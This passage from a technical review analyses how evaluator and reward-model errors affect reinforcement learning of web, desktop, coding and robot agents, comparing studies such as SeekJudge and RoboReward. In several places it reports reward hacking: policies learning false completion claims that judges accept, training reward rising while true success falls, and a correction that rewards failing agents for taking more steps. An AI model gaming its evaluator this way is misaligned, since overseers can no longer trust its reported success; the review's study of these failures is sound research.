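By the paper's own algebra, the first two columns should be the same, so the 3.7-point drop from 76.5 to 72.8 suggests that results vary a lot from run to run. The paper instead treats the drop as confirmation that the backward correction needs the adjustment. The full method's gains are smaller than this drop, at 2.2 to 2.8 points, though all three are in the same direction.

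With Dr.GRPO, the backward correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points when real reward models scored the maths answers. It added 0.1 and 1.5 points on a programming task. In three tests with artificial noise, the Llama model trained on corrected rewards beat the same model trained on perfect rewards. An unbiased correction can at best match the perfect reward on average, so something else must have contributed. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest a regularising effect.

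Cai and colleagues compared several ways of using real evaluators, also on mathematics. In "Appeals", each successful appeal through TinyV earns a reward, and the update is not corrected. The figures are average first-try scores (%) on six benchmarks.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
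| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Appeals with forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

Appeals alone did worse than the plain checker for three of the four models. Adding the forward correction gave the best average for all four models, 1.4 to 2.4 points above the checker. When one success in eight tries is enough, that lead disappears for two of them.

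It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from knowing ρ−. The last row differs from the one above it in both the correction and the way GRPO normalises rewards, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes. In another test, where the true ρ− was 0.2, Cai and colleagues set the ρ− used in the forward correction to values from 0.1 to 0.3, and the results barely changed. They present this as robustness, but it could also mean that the value hardly matters.

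The same question applies to Cai and colleagues' format test, where the corrections had their largest effect. The backward correction raised the average from 17.6% to 31.2%, and the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. Cai and colleagues describe their formulas as correcting for an average rate in such cases, which would leave the difference between formats in place. The changes to GRPO's normalisation probably account for some of the gain.

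The judge's poor results have a simpler explanation. On 500 answers, a language-model verifier in the same study made 81 false negatives and 168 false positives. The rates of 16.2% and 33.6% given earlier are shares of all 500 answers, rather than of the successes and failures respectively, so the J of 0.50 based on them is too high. The correct J is below 0.04 for any split between successes and failures. If the judge used in training was similar, it gave the policy almost no information about which answers were successes, and correcting for its error rates could not have added any.

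### A test on computer-use agents

In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) applied the backward correction to UI-TARS, an existing agent that operates desktop software. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each attempt with a prediction from a second trained model, the critic, rather than with a group of other attempts.

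The evaluator was a general-purpose vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, which received only the instruction and the final screenshot. The researchers wrote 60 tasks for each of 42 applications on each of macOS, Windows and Linux, 7,560 in all. They used two thirds of these for training, along with tasks from three other datasets, and the remaining third to estimate the evaluator's error rates on each operating system. They compared the untrained agent with agents trained using PPO in four ways, with either raw or corrected rewards and either one model for all systems or a separate model for each. The table shows success rates (%) on three benchmarks, one for each operating system.

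| Set-up | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| One model, raw reward | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| One model, corrected reward | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| Model per system, raw reward | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| Model per system, corrected reward | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

The best set-up beat the untrained agent by 12.6 points on average. Training on the raw reward accounts for 7.5 of those points, and the correction adds the other 5.1 (5.4 on macOS, 8.5 on Windows and 1.4 on Linux). With one model for all operating systems, the correction adds only 1.4 to 2.0 points. According to the paper's conclusion, raw rewards slightly reduced performance on OSWorld, but its results show a gain of at least 10 points.

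Better information about the evaluator does not easily explain this pattern. When a model is trained on a single system, the error rates are constant, so the correction only shifts and rescales the reward. The rates vary only for the shared model, yet it gained less. On Linux, the published error counts imply a ρ+ of about 25%, a ρ− of about 52% and a J of only 0.23. The correction there makes the gap between the two rewards more than four times as large but adds just 1.4 points.

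PPO may respond to a shift or rescaling of the reward in ways that GRPO doesn't, for instance because the size of the reward affects how the critic learns. Sumyk and Kosovan also discount the final reward according to the number of steps. A rejected attempt earns 0 under raw rewards, whatever its length, but a negative amount under corrected rewards. Discounting brings that amount closer to 0 as the attempt gets longer, so an agent that is going to fail gets a higher reward by taking more steps. Chance could also explain the results, since the paper gives one success rate per set-up and no measure of variation between runs. The results are encouraging for agents trained on a cheap judge, but they are weaker evidence for the correction itself.

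### What correction cannot repair

The backward correction depends on accurate estimates of the error rates. Cai and colleagues found that it worked well when they underestimated the rates but got worse when they overestimated them, because overestimating shrinks the estimate of J and makes the rewards more extreme. The estimates can also become outdated. Sumyk and Kosovan note that a better agent reaches different screens, where the evaluator may err more or less often than it did on the calibration tasks.

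Frequent re-estimation doesn't help with errors that the policy learns to cause. In the earlier example, the evaluator accepted every failed attempt that falsely claimed to have set a search filter. After the backward correction, those attempts still receive the highest average reward, at 1.13, compared with 1 for successes and −0.20 for other failures.

Once 95% of failures include the claim and J has fallen to −0.05, the formula with fresh estimates would give a reward of −1 to every accepted attempt and 19 to every rejected one. Successes would still average 1 and failures 0, as the theory predicts, but a failure without the claim would receive 19. Cai et al. and El Mansouri et al. both assume that J is positive, which rules out this case.

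No other pair of rates would work either. The false claim always gets the reward for acceptance, and an ordinary failure always gets the reward for rejection. A success sometimes gets one and sometimes the other, so its average reward lies between them, and one kind of failure always gets more than that average. Appeals wouldn't uncover the problem, because they recheck only rejected attempts. To fix it, the developer would have to look through accepted attempts, notice the false claims and change the evaluator.

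## Experiments that changed the evaluator and measured the trained agent

The most direct way to test how an evaluator affects the trained agent is to train the same starting policy on the same tasks once with each evaluator, then measure true success by independent means. Three studies from 2026 came close to this design, on live websites, desktop software and robot arms.

### A web agent trained under GPT-4.1 and under a smaller imitation

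Yang and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter web agent twice, once with GPT-4.1 as the judge and once with the 8-billion-parameter judge that they had trained on GPT-4.1's labels (*distillation*). The smaller judge had learned to produce both a verdict and the reasoning behind it. Both agents started from the open model Qwen3-VL-4B after it had learned to copy 412 successful demonstrations by a much larger model, and both practised on about 2,200 tasks on live websites. The table gives success rates (%) on three benchmarks.

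| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| After copying demonstrations | 60.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
| Trained under GPT-4.1 | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| Trained under the 8B judge | 68.9 | 67.3 | 68.7 | 68.3 |

The agents have almost identical averages but differ on individual benchmarks. The agent trained under the 8B judge scored 5.2 points lower than the one trained under GPT-4.1 on WebVoyager, which has general tasks on 15 popular websites, and 4.7 points higher on DeepShop, which has shopping tasks with several constraints. WebVoyager has 595 tasks and DeepShop only 150, so the agent trained under GPT-4.1 leads by 70.6% to 68.4% if every task counts equally.

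Chance could easily produce the DeepShop gap. The WebVoyager gap is about twice its standard error, so it may be real. Elsewhere in the study, Yang and colleagues treat a 4.0-point drop on WebVoyager as evidence that training only on short attempts is worse. By that standard, training with the cheaper judge also made the agent worse at general web tasks.

Language models also scored the final benchmarks, with GPT-4o scoring WebVoyager and DeepShop and o4-mini scoring Online-Mind2Web. Neither supplied the reward, but they and GPT-4.1 all come from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes. If GPT-4o tends to accept the same false claims as GPT-4.1, both trained agents will look better than they are. The tie is therefore good evidence that the small judge can stand in for GPT-4.1, but weaker evidence of how often either agent actually completes its tasks.

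Yang and colleagues inspected 100 failed attempts by hand. They attributed 51% to blocked pages and other website problems, and 9% to unclear tasks or judge errors. Inspecting failures can reveal false negatives but not false positives, which would be among the attempts judged successful.

The 8B judge's measured accuracy also depends on whose labels it is compared with. On 500 held-out trajectories from different stages of training, it agreed with GPT-4.1's labels 89.8% of the time and had an F1 of 92.1%. It scored higher than GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-32B and WebJudge-7B, but it was the only one of the four trained to reproduce GPT-4.1's labels. On AgentRewardBench, where human experts supplied the labels, its F1 was slightly below GPT-4o's.

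Those two agreement figures imply that both judges accepted about 297 trajectories, both rejected about 152, and they disagreed on about 51. If GPT-4.1's verdicts were all correct, the small judge's Youden index would be between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on how the disagreements split between false accepts and false rejects. Random errors at that level should slow training only a little, which fits the similar averages.

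A third run used Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge without further training. Training reward rose higher than in the other runs, but the agent succeeded much less often on Online-Mind2Web, which Yang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. This is the study's clearest evidence that the choice of judge matters, because the untuned judge is the same size as the one that worked. But GPT-4.1 scored this comparison, which favoured the two agents trained on rewards from GPT-4.1 or from the judge that imitated it. That bias probably doesn't explain such a large gap, though a human check of a few dozen attempts would have confirmed whether it does.

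The distilled judge saves about $545 in fees per training run. At the same price per verdict, the 12,500 labels used to train it would have cost about $158, so the saving covers them within the first run.

The training method also affects how much damage a judge's errors do. Instead of using GRPO, Yang and colleagues tried training the policy only to copy the attempts that the judge accepted. Its success rate on Online-Mind2Web fell below 30%, while the GRPO agent passed 50%. A policy trained this way also copies the attempts that the judge wrongly accepted, and it learns nothing from rejected ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the copying run also lacked the filter that discards groups with identical rewards.

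### Desktop agents trained under rules and under model judges

Yang and colleagues couldn't compare their judges with rule-based checks, because live websites rarely have them. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *SeekJudge*, using OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks with its own rule-based checks. They say theirs is the first study to train computer-use agents on a model's reward instead of a benchmark's own rules and compare the two. In one earlier web study, agents trained on a model's reward did better than agents trained on a rule-based reward, but the rule only matched the agent's actions against a reference, and GPT-5 scored the results.

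The researchers had reason to doubt the rules. OpenAI's Codex agent and the official rules disagreed on 71 of about 1,000 trajectories from another benchmark. A person who didn't know which evaluator had given each verdict sided with Codex in 48 of them.

#### How the SeekJudge evaluator works

SeekJudge uses one 9-billion-parameter model for four judging roles. For each step, *Condense* compares the screenshots before and after the action and writes a few lines about what changed, and *Ground* identifies the button or field at the coordinates the agent clicked. These notes form a text timeline of the attempt. *Seek* reads the timeline and, if it needs more evidence, chooses one screenshot and writes a question about it, which *Analyze* answers from that screenshot alone. Seek can repeat this for up to eight rounds before it gives its scores.

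The design follows from a test Wan and colleagues ran on 123 attempts, each of which could be judged from a single screenshot. They always showed that screenshot to CUAJudge, an existing judge that reads many images at once. As they added other screenshots from the same attempt, the judge's F1 fell from 68% to 61%. Precision fell from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly, so the extra screenshots made the judge more lenient. Adding images of pure noise that took up the same amount of input did not cause a similar decline.

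Wan and colleagues ran the same four roles with larger models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on about 11,000 trajectories from websites, desktops and Android phones. They then trained the judge, Qwen3.5-9B, to reproduce the larger models' outputs. None of the tasks in these trajectories had the same goal as an OSWorld task, so the judge was trained on computer use in general but not on the tasks it would score.

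The result is a finer-grained reward than a yes or no. Seek rates the attempt on seven scales, such as how much of the task the agent completed and how reliable the evidence of success is. A small statistical model turns these ratings into a trajectory score S. Seek also puts each step into one of nine classes, each worth a fixed number of points, from +0.15 for completing a subgoal to −0.15 for a harmful action or a false claim of completion. The reward for an attempt with N steps is:

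R = S + (2/N) × (sum of the step scores)

Suppose an attempt has S = 0.60 and ten steps, of which two complete subgoals, one is harmful and seven are neutral. The step scores add up to 0.15, so R is 0.63. When all eight attempts in a group fail, a yes-or-no evaluator gives them the same score, so GRPO can't learn from them. This reward can still score an attempt that got halfway higher than one that made no progress.

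#### Results of the training runs

Wan and colleagues used two starting models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and trained separate policies for the Chrome browser, the Impress presentation program and tasks in the operating system itself. They compared rewards from OSWorld's rules, two existing judges (CUAJudge and OS-Themis) and SeekJudge. Every run lasted 75 training steps. They tested each policy on held-out tasks every 15 steps, scored all the tests with OSWorld's rules and averaged the results. The table shows test success rates (%).

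| Starting model and reward | Chrome | Impress | Operating system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, rules | 12.75 | 30.43 | 25.56 | 22.91 |
| UI-TARS, CUAJudge | 13.91 | 33.48 | 26.11 | 24.50 |
| UI-TARS, OS-Themis | 10.14 | 32.46 | 25.00 | 22.53 |
| UI-TARS, SeekJudge | 16.23 | 38.84 | 28.89 | 27.99 |
| Qwen3-VL, rules | 14.49 | 49.28 | 26.67 | 30.15 |
| Qwen3-VL, CUAJudge | 14.20 | 40.58 | 20.56 | 25.11 |
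| Qwen3-VL, OS-Themis | 11.01 | 40.87 | 25.00 | 25.63 |
| Qwen3-VL, SeekJudge | 20.58 | 50.14 | 24.17 | 31.63 |

Policies trained with SeekJudge beat those trained with the rules in five of the six settings, by 3.3 points on average, even though the rules also scored the tests, which should have favoured the policies trained on them. The other two judges roughly matched the rules on UI-TARS but did about five points worse on Qwen3-VL, so a model judge is not always a good substitute for rules.

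Wan and colleagues estimate the standard error of the 3.3-point gap at 1.15 points. They repeated three of their runs and found that test success varied between repeats with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, which gives a standard error of 2.0 × √(2/6) for a difference between two rewards averaged over six settings. The gap is therefore about 2.9 standard errors. But three pairs of runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, so a t-test at the 5% level would require a gap of about 3.2 standard errors. By the same calculation, the standard error for one starting model is about 1.6 points. The 5.1-point gap on UI-TARS is about three times that size, and the 1.5-point gap on Qwen3-VL is slightly smaller than one standard error.

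The task sets are also very small, with 23 test tasks each for Chrome and Impress and 12 for the operating system. Repeated runs on the same tasks can't show how the results would change with different tasks. The operating system results may be noisier than the 2.0-point figure suggests. When Wan and colleagues tried a variant that rewards each step separately, success on the operating system test tasks fell by 10.0 points for UI-TARS and rose by 10.3 for Qwen3-VL.

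The small training sets may help explain why the policies trained on rules did worse on new tasks. Chrome and Impress each had 23 or 24 training tasks, and the operating system had 12. If each batch holds eight tasks with eight attempts each, a policy makes about 200 attempts at every Chrome task and 400 at every operating-system task. On the training tasks, the policies trained on rules did best, with average success rates of 46.6% and 56.2%, compared with 38.9% and 48.9% for those trained with SeekJudge. Their lead disappeared on new tasks, which suggests that they had overfitted.

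More tasks might therefore narrow the gap. Longer training might too, because success under the rules was still rising steadily through the five tests, and the average over those tests is higher for policies that improve early. However, the SeekJudge policies led at all five.

#### Judge accuracy and reward detail

Part of SeekJudge's advantage could come from its finer-grained reward rather than its accuracy, since CUAJudge, OS-Themis and the rules gave only a yes or no. Wan and colleagues tested this by training UI-TARS on Impress with simplified versions of the SeekJudge reward.

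| Reward | Success on training tasks (%) | Success on test tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, yes or no | 43.00 | 30.43 |
| SeekJudge, yes or no | 21.08 | 35.94 |
| SeekJudge, trajectory score | 24.25 | 33.62 |
| SeekJudge, trajectory score and step scores | 30.06 | 38.84 |

With a yes-or-no reward, SeekJudge still beat the rules by 5.5 points, CUAJudge by 2.5 and OS-Themis by 3.5. The full reward added another 2.9 points. About two thirds of the gain over the rules therefore seems to have come from the verdicts and one third from the extra detail, but this split is very uncertain because the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Replacing the yes-or-no reward with the trajectory score alone lowered test success by 2.3 points.

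It is also unclear how much of SeekJudge's lead over the other judges comes from its underlying model. The SeekJudge reward came from the trained 9-billion-parameter model, but Wan and colleagues don't say which models ran CUAJudge and OS-Themis during training. In their offline tests, CUAJudge ran on GPT-5-mini or an untuned Qwen3-VL-8B, and OS-Themis ran on Qwen3-VL-8B. If these two judges also ran on Qwen3-VL-8B during training, the comparison gives little evidence about large general-purpose judges.

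SeekJudge also depended partly on the rules. Before training, Wan and colleagues fitted the statistical model behind S to about 1,000 attempts by the untrained policies, labelled by OSWorld's rules. A developer without such rules couldn't do this. In a check on UI-TARS and Impress, Wan and colleagues replaced the fitted model with a version not fitted to any of the policies' attempts. Test success was 36.5%, compared with 38.8% for the fitted model, but 6.1 points higher than with the rules, so the fitting doesn't seem to account for most of the gain.

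They also recorded how often each judge and the rules accepted the same training attempts. On Qwen3-VL, the share that CUAJudge accepted rose by 30.1 points during training, while the share that the rules accepted rose by 5.1. For SeekJudge, the increases were 13.7 and 9.5 points. The rules sometimes reject good work, but those errors are unlikely to explain all of the 25-point gap under CUAJudge, which looks like reward hacking.

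A slow judge also leaves the training hardware idle. SeekJudge can write its notes on each step while the agent is still working, leaving only the final questions for the end. With Qwen3-VL, this reduced the average time for a round of interaction from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds.

### Robot arms trained under human and model rewards

Rules are even harder to write for a robot, because no file or web address records whether a toy is on a towel. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained vision-language models to watch a video of a robot's attempt and rate the final state from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met).

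They measure accuracy by *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the predicted rating and the right one. If the right ratings for three videos are 5, 3 and 1 and a model predicts 4, 3 and 3, its errors are 1, 0 and 2, and its mean absolute error is 1. If the five ratings were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have a mean absolute error of 1.2.

#### Accuracy and success in simulation

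Lee and colleagues first worked in Robomimic, a set of simulated robot tasks in which the robot's progress can be read from the simulator. They trained Qwen2.5-VL to predict three kinds of reward from video: success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, and progress in five levels. They then used each kind of reward to improve a robot policy already trained on demonstrations.

The two progress rewards worked almost as well as the simulator's own success check, while the learned success-or-failure reward did much worse. A yes-or-no reward was good enough for training only when it was correct, and the model's predictions were too imperfect. This supports the idea that some of SeekJudge's gain could come from its graded scores. Lee and colleagues chose five levels because people can label them more consistently than a continuous scale.

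Next, they saved versions of the five-level reward model at several points in its training, with different levels of accuracy, and trained policies with each version and with the original untuned model. Across three tasks, more accurate reward models led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83, which corresponds to about 69% of the variation in policy success. All the reward models were versions of one model, tested on the kind of video they would score during policy training, so the correlation may be weaker among judges that make different kinds of mistakes.

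#### Making examples of failure

A reward model needs failures in its training data, but most collections of robot videos contain only successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues used two sources. The first, Open X-Embodiment, combines about a million demonstrations from many laboratories. Lee and colleagues gave every video they took from it a rating of 5. The second, RoboArena, contains real attempts by robot policies, both good and bad, with progress scores from people.

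They made failures out of the successful videos by either changing the instruction or cutting the video off before the robot finished. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, a language model might propose the new instruction "place pepper in the shelf" or "clean the pot on the stove". The video shows partial progress on the first, because the robot moved the pepper, and no success on the second. A vision-language model then checked each example and threw out those whose rating didn't match the video.

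The process produced 45,072 training examples, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing. People checked every test example, and no task description appeared in both training and test data. Lee and colleagues then trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL and compared them with 20 other models. The table shows the mean absolute error for some of these models.

| Reward model | All test data | RoboArena only |
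|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, untuned | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, untuned | 1.032 | 0.929 |

GPT-5 mini comes close to the adapted 8B model overall, but the gap is wider on RoboArena, where the failures are ones that real policies made. The overall figure is an average over more than 20 collections of videos, so RoboArena accounts for only about a twentieth of it, even though it supplies over a third of the test videos.

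The training data had less effect on those natural failures than on the rest of the test. It reduced the 8B model's error by 0.079 on RoboArena and by 0.234 on the other collections. The failures in the other collections were created the same way as the training data, by changing instructions and shortening videos, so part of the larger improvement may come from the model having trained on failures made that way.

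Lee and colleagues also trained the 4B model without some of the artificial failures. Its error rose from 0.845 to 1.075 without the shortened videos, and to 1.450 without any artificial failures, far worse than the untuned model's 1.032. In that last case, every remaining video from Open X-Embodiment had a rating of 5, so the model could have learned to give that rating to anything that looked like one of them. On RoboArena the error hardly changed, at 0.806 with all the data, 0.813 without shortened videos and 0.797 without any artificial failures. The artificial failures help a model recognise similar ones across many robots and scenes. It is less certain that they help it score a policy in training, because Lee and colleagues did not train any robots using the models that saw fewer artificial failures.

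#### Trials on a real robot

For the final test, Lee and colleagues used a WidowX arm and a policy that had learned many tasks from demonstrations. They trained it on two tasks that were not in RoboReward's training data: moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt. The reward came at the end of each attempt from a person, RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for reasoning about the physical world. They then tested each policy 20 times on each task.

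| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward, the adapted model, clearly did better than Gemini. If the two policies were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time on the monkey task and 5% on the drawer task. The policy trained with the human reward had five more successes than RoboReward's on the monkey task and two more on the drawer task, which is too few to be sure of a difference. These calculations account for chance in the trials but not in training, and the reported results give only one success rate per reward and task. Lee and colleagues describe Gemini's effect on the drawer task as minimal, although success rose from 2 trials in 20 to 9.

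Lee and colleagues didn't try GPT-5 mini as the evaluator, although it had almost the same overall error as RoboReward 8B, so the experiment can't show that an adapted model beats the best general-purpose one. They also didn't try the untuned Qwen3-VL 8B, which would have shown how much the adaptation itself contributed. The rewards also differed in form, since the person gave only 0 or 1 while the models gave ratings from 1 to 5.

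#### A less favourable result from another group

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested RoboReward 8B on simulated tasks from the ManiSkill3 benchmark. Their starting policy succeeded 55.6% of the time. After training, it succeeded 53.4% of the time with RoboReward, 58.9% with their own adapted model, and 60.7% with a reward from the simulator's internal state.

The result doesn't directly contradict the robot trials. Wu and colleagues asked for a new reward every ten steps during an attempt, while RoboReward was trained to rate how attempts end. They also built one of the competing models and trained one policy per reward. Even the simulator's reward added only about five points, so the test could do little to distinguish good rewards from bad ones. Still, the result suggests that a reward model's success on one robot set-up may not carry over to another.

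Wu and colleagues also compared their adapted model with the untuned Qwen3-VL 8B it came from, a comparison the RoboReward trials did not include. In simulation, policies trained on the adapted model's progress scores had a success rate 4.6 points higher than policies trained on the untuned model's scores. Adaptation barely changed the model's accuracy in judging whether the robot had finished (69.4% against 69.2%), and policies trained on those yes-or-no judgments performed about equally well.

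The real-robot experiments used the scores to choose which recorded attempts a policy should copy. This is not reinforcement learning, but it depends on the evaluator in a similar way. The table shows success rates (%) over 60 trials per task.

| Task | Before | Scored by untuned model | Scored by adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put toy giraffe in bowl | 38.3 | 45.0 | 56.7 |
| Stack can on cube | 43.3 | 31.7 | 55.0 |
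| Open drawer | 46.7 | 18.3 | 61.7 |
| Pull tissue from box | 8.3 | 95.0 | 88.3 |

Training with the untuned model's scores produced the best policy on the tissue task but made the policy worse on two others. Training with the adapted model's scores improved the policy on all four tasks.

### The three main studies compared

The three main studies each compared the adapted evaluator with a different alternative. Yang and colleagues compared it with the larger model whose labels it had learned from, Wan and colleagues with code, and Lee and colleagues with a different company's robotics model and with a person. Their results therefore don't give a single estimate of the effect of adaptation. The studies also differ in how independent their measure of success was from the training reward.

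| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Who measured success | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4.1, an 8B judge trained on its labels, or an untuned 8B judge | Starting policy, tasks and algorithm | GPT-4o and o4-mini, or GPT-4.1 for the untuned judge | 68.4% under GPT-4.1 and 68.3% under the trained judge; much lower under the untuned one | OpenAI models supplied or shaped the main rewards and also scored the agents |
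| Wan and colleagues | OSWorld's rules, CUAJudge, OS-Themis or SeekJudge | Two starting models, tasks, algorithm and training length | OSWorld's rules | SeekJudge 27.99% and rules 22.91% on UI-TARS; 31.63% and 30.15% on Qwen3-VL | 12 to 23 test tasks per domain, and SeekJudge's reward was also finer-grained |
| Lee and colleagues | A person, RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Starting policy, algorithm and number of steps | Trials on the real robot | 50% and 80% under RoboReward, 10% and 45% under Gemini, 75% and 90% under a person | 20 trials per task, with no test of GPT-5 mini or the untuned model as the reward |

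## Which tests of an evaluator predict the trained agent's success

In the RoboReward experiments, more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies (correlation 0.83), but Lee and colleagues had to train a policy with each reward model to measure this. Most developers don't have the resources to do that. Instead, they test a candidate evaluator on finished attempts whose outcomes they already know, and use the results to estimate how well it will work in training. Developers can score this test in several ways, which can give conflicting results.

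### Three measurements on the same six attempts

Suppose an agent makes six attempts at one task and three of them succeed. Three invented evaluators score every attempt from 0 to 1.

| Evaluator | Scores of the successes | Scores of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.90, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Squeezed | 0.94, 0.93, 0.89 | 0.91, 0.88, 0.87 |
| Top-only | 0.90, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 |

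The simplest test is selection: does the highest score go to a success? All three evaluators pass.

*AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The spread evaluator orders eight of the nine success-failure pairs here correctly, for an AUC of 0.89. The squeezed evaluator ranks the attempts in the same order, so it has the same AUC. The top-only evaluator orders three pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.33, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random scores. For a yes-or-no evaluator, AUC equals (1 + J)/2, where J is the Youden index, so the two measures carry the same information.

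*Expected calibration error* (ECE) treats each score as a probability of success. To compute it, researchers group attempts into bins by score and find the gap between the average score and the success rate in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of attempts in its bin. With two bins split at 0.5, the spread evaluator's upper bin has an average score of 0.77 and a success rate of 0.67, and its lower bin has an average score of 0.30 and a success rate of 0.33. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.03, so the ECE is 0.07.

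*Reward variance* here is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean within one group of attempts at the same task. The last column below shows the average GRPO advantage of successes minus that of failures.

| Evaluator | AUC | Calibration error | Reward variance | Advantage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.066 | +1.30 |
| Squeezed | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.0007 | +1.30 |
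| Top-only | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.066 | −0.52 |

GRPO trains the policy identically with the squeezed and spread evaluators, even though the squeezed one is badly calibrated and has a hundredth of the variance. Their scores differ only by a shift and a rescaling, which GRPO's normalisation cancels. The top-only evaluator has the same calibration error as the squeezed one, but it pushes the policy towards failure. Dr.GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its signal from the squeezed evaluator would be a tenth as large as from the spread one.

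Pooling attempts from many tasks can also hide an evaluator's inability to distinguish between attempts at the same task. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of its attempts at an easy task and 10% of its attempts at a hard one. An evaluator that gives 0.9 to every easy attempt and 0.1 to every hard attempt has a calibration error of 0 and a pooled AUC of 0.90. But it provides no training signal for GRPO, because all attempts at the same task get the same score. Measuring reward variance within each group would reveal this, and so would testing whether the evaluator can select a successful attempt from several at the same task.

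### Two coding evaluators that select equally well

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) studied evaluators for coding agents that fix reported bugs in real software projects. Each evaluator reads the full record of an attempt and the final code change, then predicts YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75.

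Two early versions of an evaluator, A and B, improved the agent's success rate by similar amounts (4.7% and 4.5%) when used to select among finished attempts. When each was used as the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy improved smoothly with A, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

Evaluator A's AUC was 0.095 higher than Evaluator B's, and its calibration error was about a third of B's. On eight randomly chosen tasks with 32 attempts each, A mostly gave high scores to successes and low scores to failures, while B's scores for successes and failures overlapped. Selection depends only on the top-scoring attempt, but training uses the scores of all the attempts. These results are good evidence that a selection test alone is not enough to predict the trained agent's success.

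It is much weaker evidence about calibration, because A was better on both measures. The evaluators also learned from different data. Shum and colleagues later trained a policy with a third evaluator, which they call poorly calibrated, but that evaluator also had a lower AUC.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | "Poorly calibrated" evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training attempts | 20,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
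| Successes to failures | 2:1 | 1:4 | 1:2 |
| Models that made the attempts | Several | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Source of the tasks | Several collections | SWE-rebench | SWE-rebench |

Shum and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for calibration. If the evaluator's scores match the true success rates, they argue, the average policy update equals the update from true success. The argument needs a further assumption, that among attempts with the same score, success is unrelated to the direction of the update. Without it, the claim can fail. For example, an evaluator that gives every attempt the policy's average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but the agent learns nothing from it.

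### What changes AUC and what changes calibration

Shum and colleagues trained many more evaluators to find out which training data works best, and tested them on attempts by two of Alibaba's coding models, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max. In one set of experiments, they kept the amount of data fixed and varied the ratio of successes to failures.

| Successes to failures | AUC, Flash | Calibration error, Flash | AUC, Max | Calibration error, Max |
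|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 0.755 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 0.734 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 0.736 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 0.742 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 0.738 | 0.541 |

The ratio of successful to failed attempts in the evaluator's training data has a large effect on calibration and a small one on AUC. This is probably because the evaluator learns the success rate in that data. With a ratio of 1:8, only 11% of the training attempts succeed, but Max succeeds 67% of the time, so the evaluator's scores are much too low. AUC changes little because it depends only on the order of the scores, which stays mostly the same when they are all lowered.

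Two of the evaluators could be used to separate the effect of calibration from that of AUC. On Max's attempts, the 1:1 and 1:8 evaluators have almost the same AUC (0.734 and 0.738), but their calibration errors are 0.157 and 0.541. Training one policy with each would show whether calibration matters by itself. Shum and colleagues didn't do this, and judged these evaluators only by AUC, calibration and selection. Because their training algorithm normalises rewards within each group, as GRPO does, the two policies might differ much less than the evaluators' calibration errors do.

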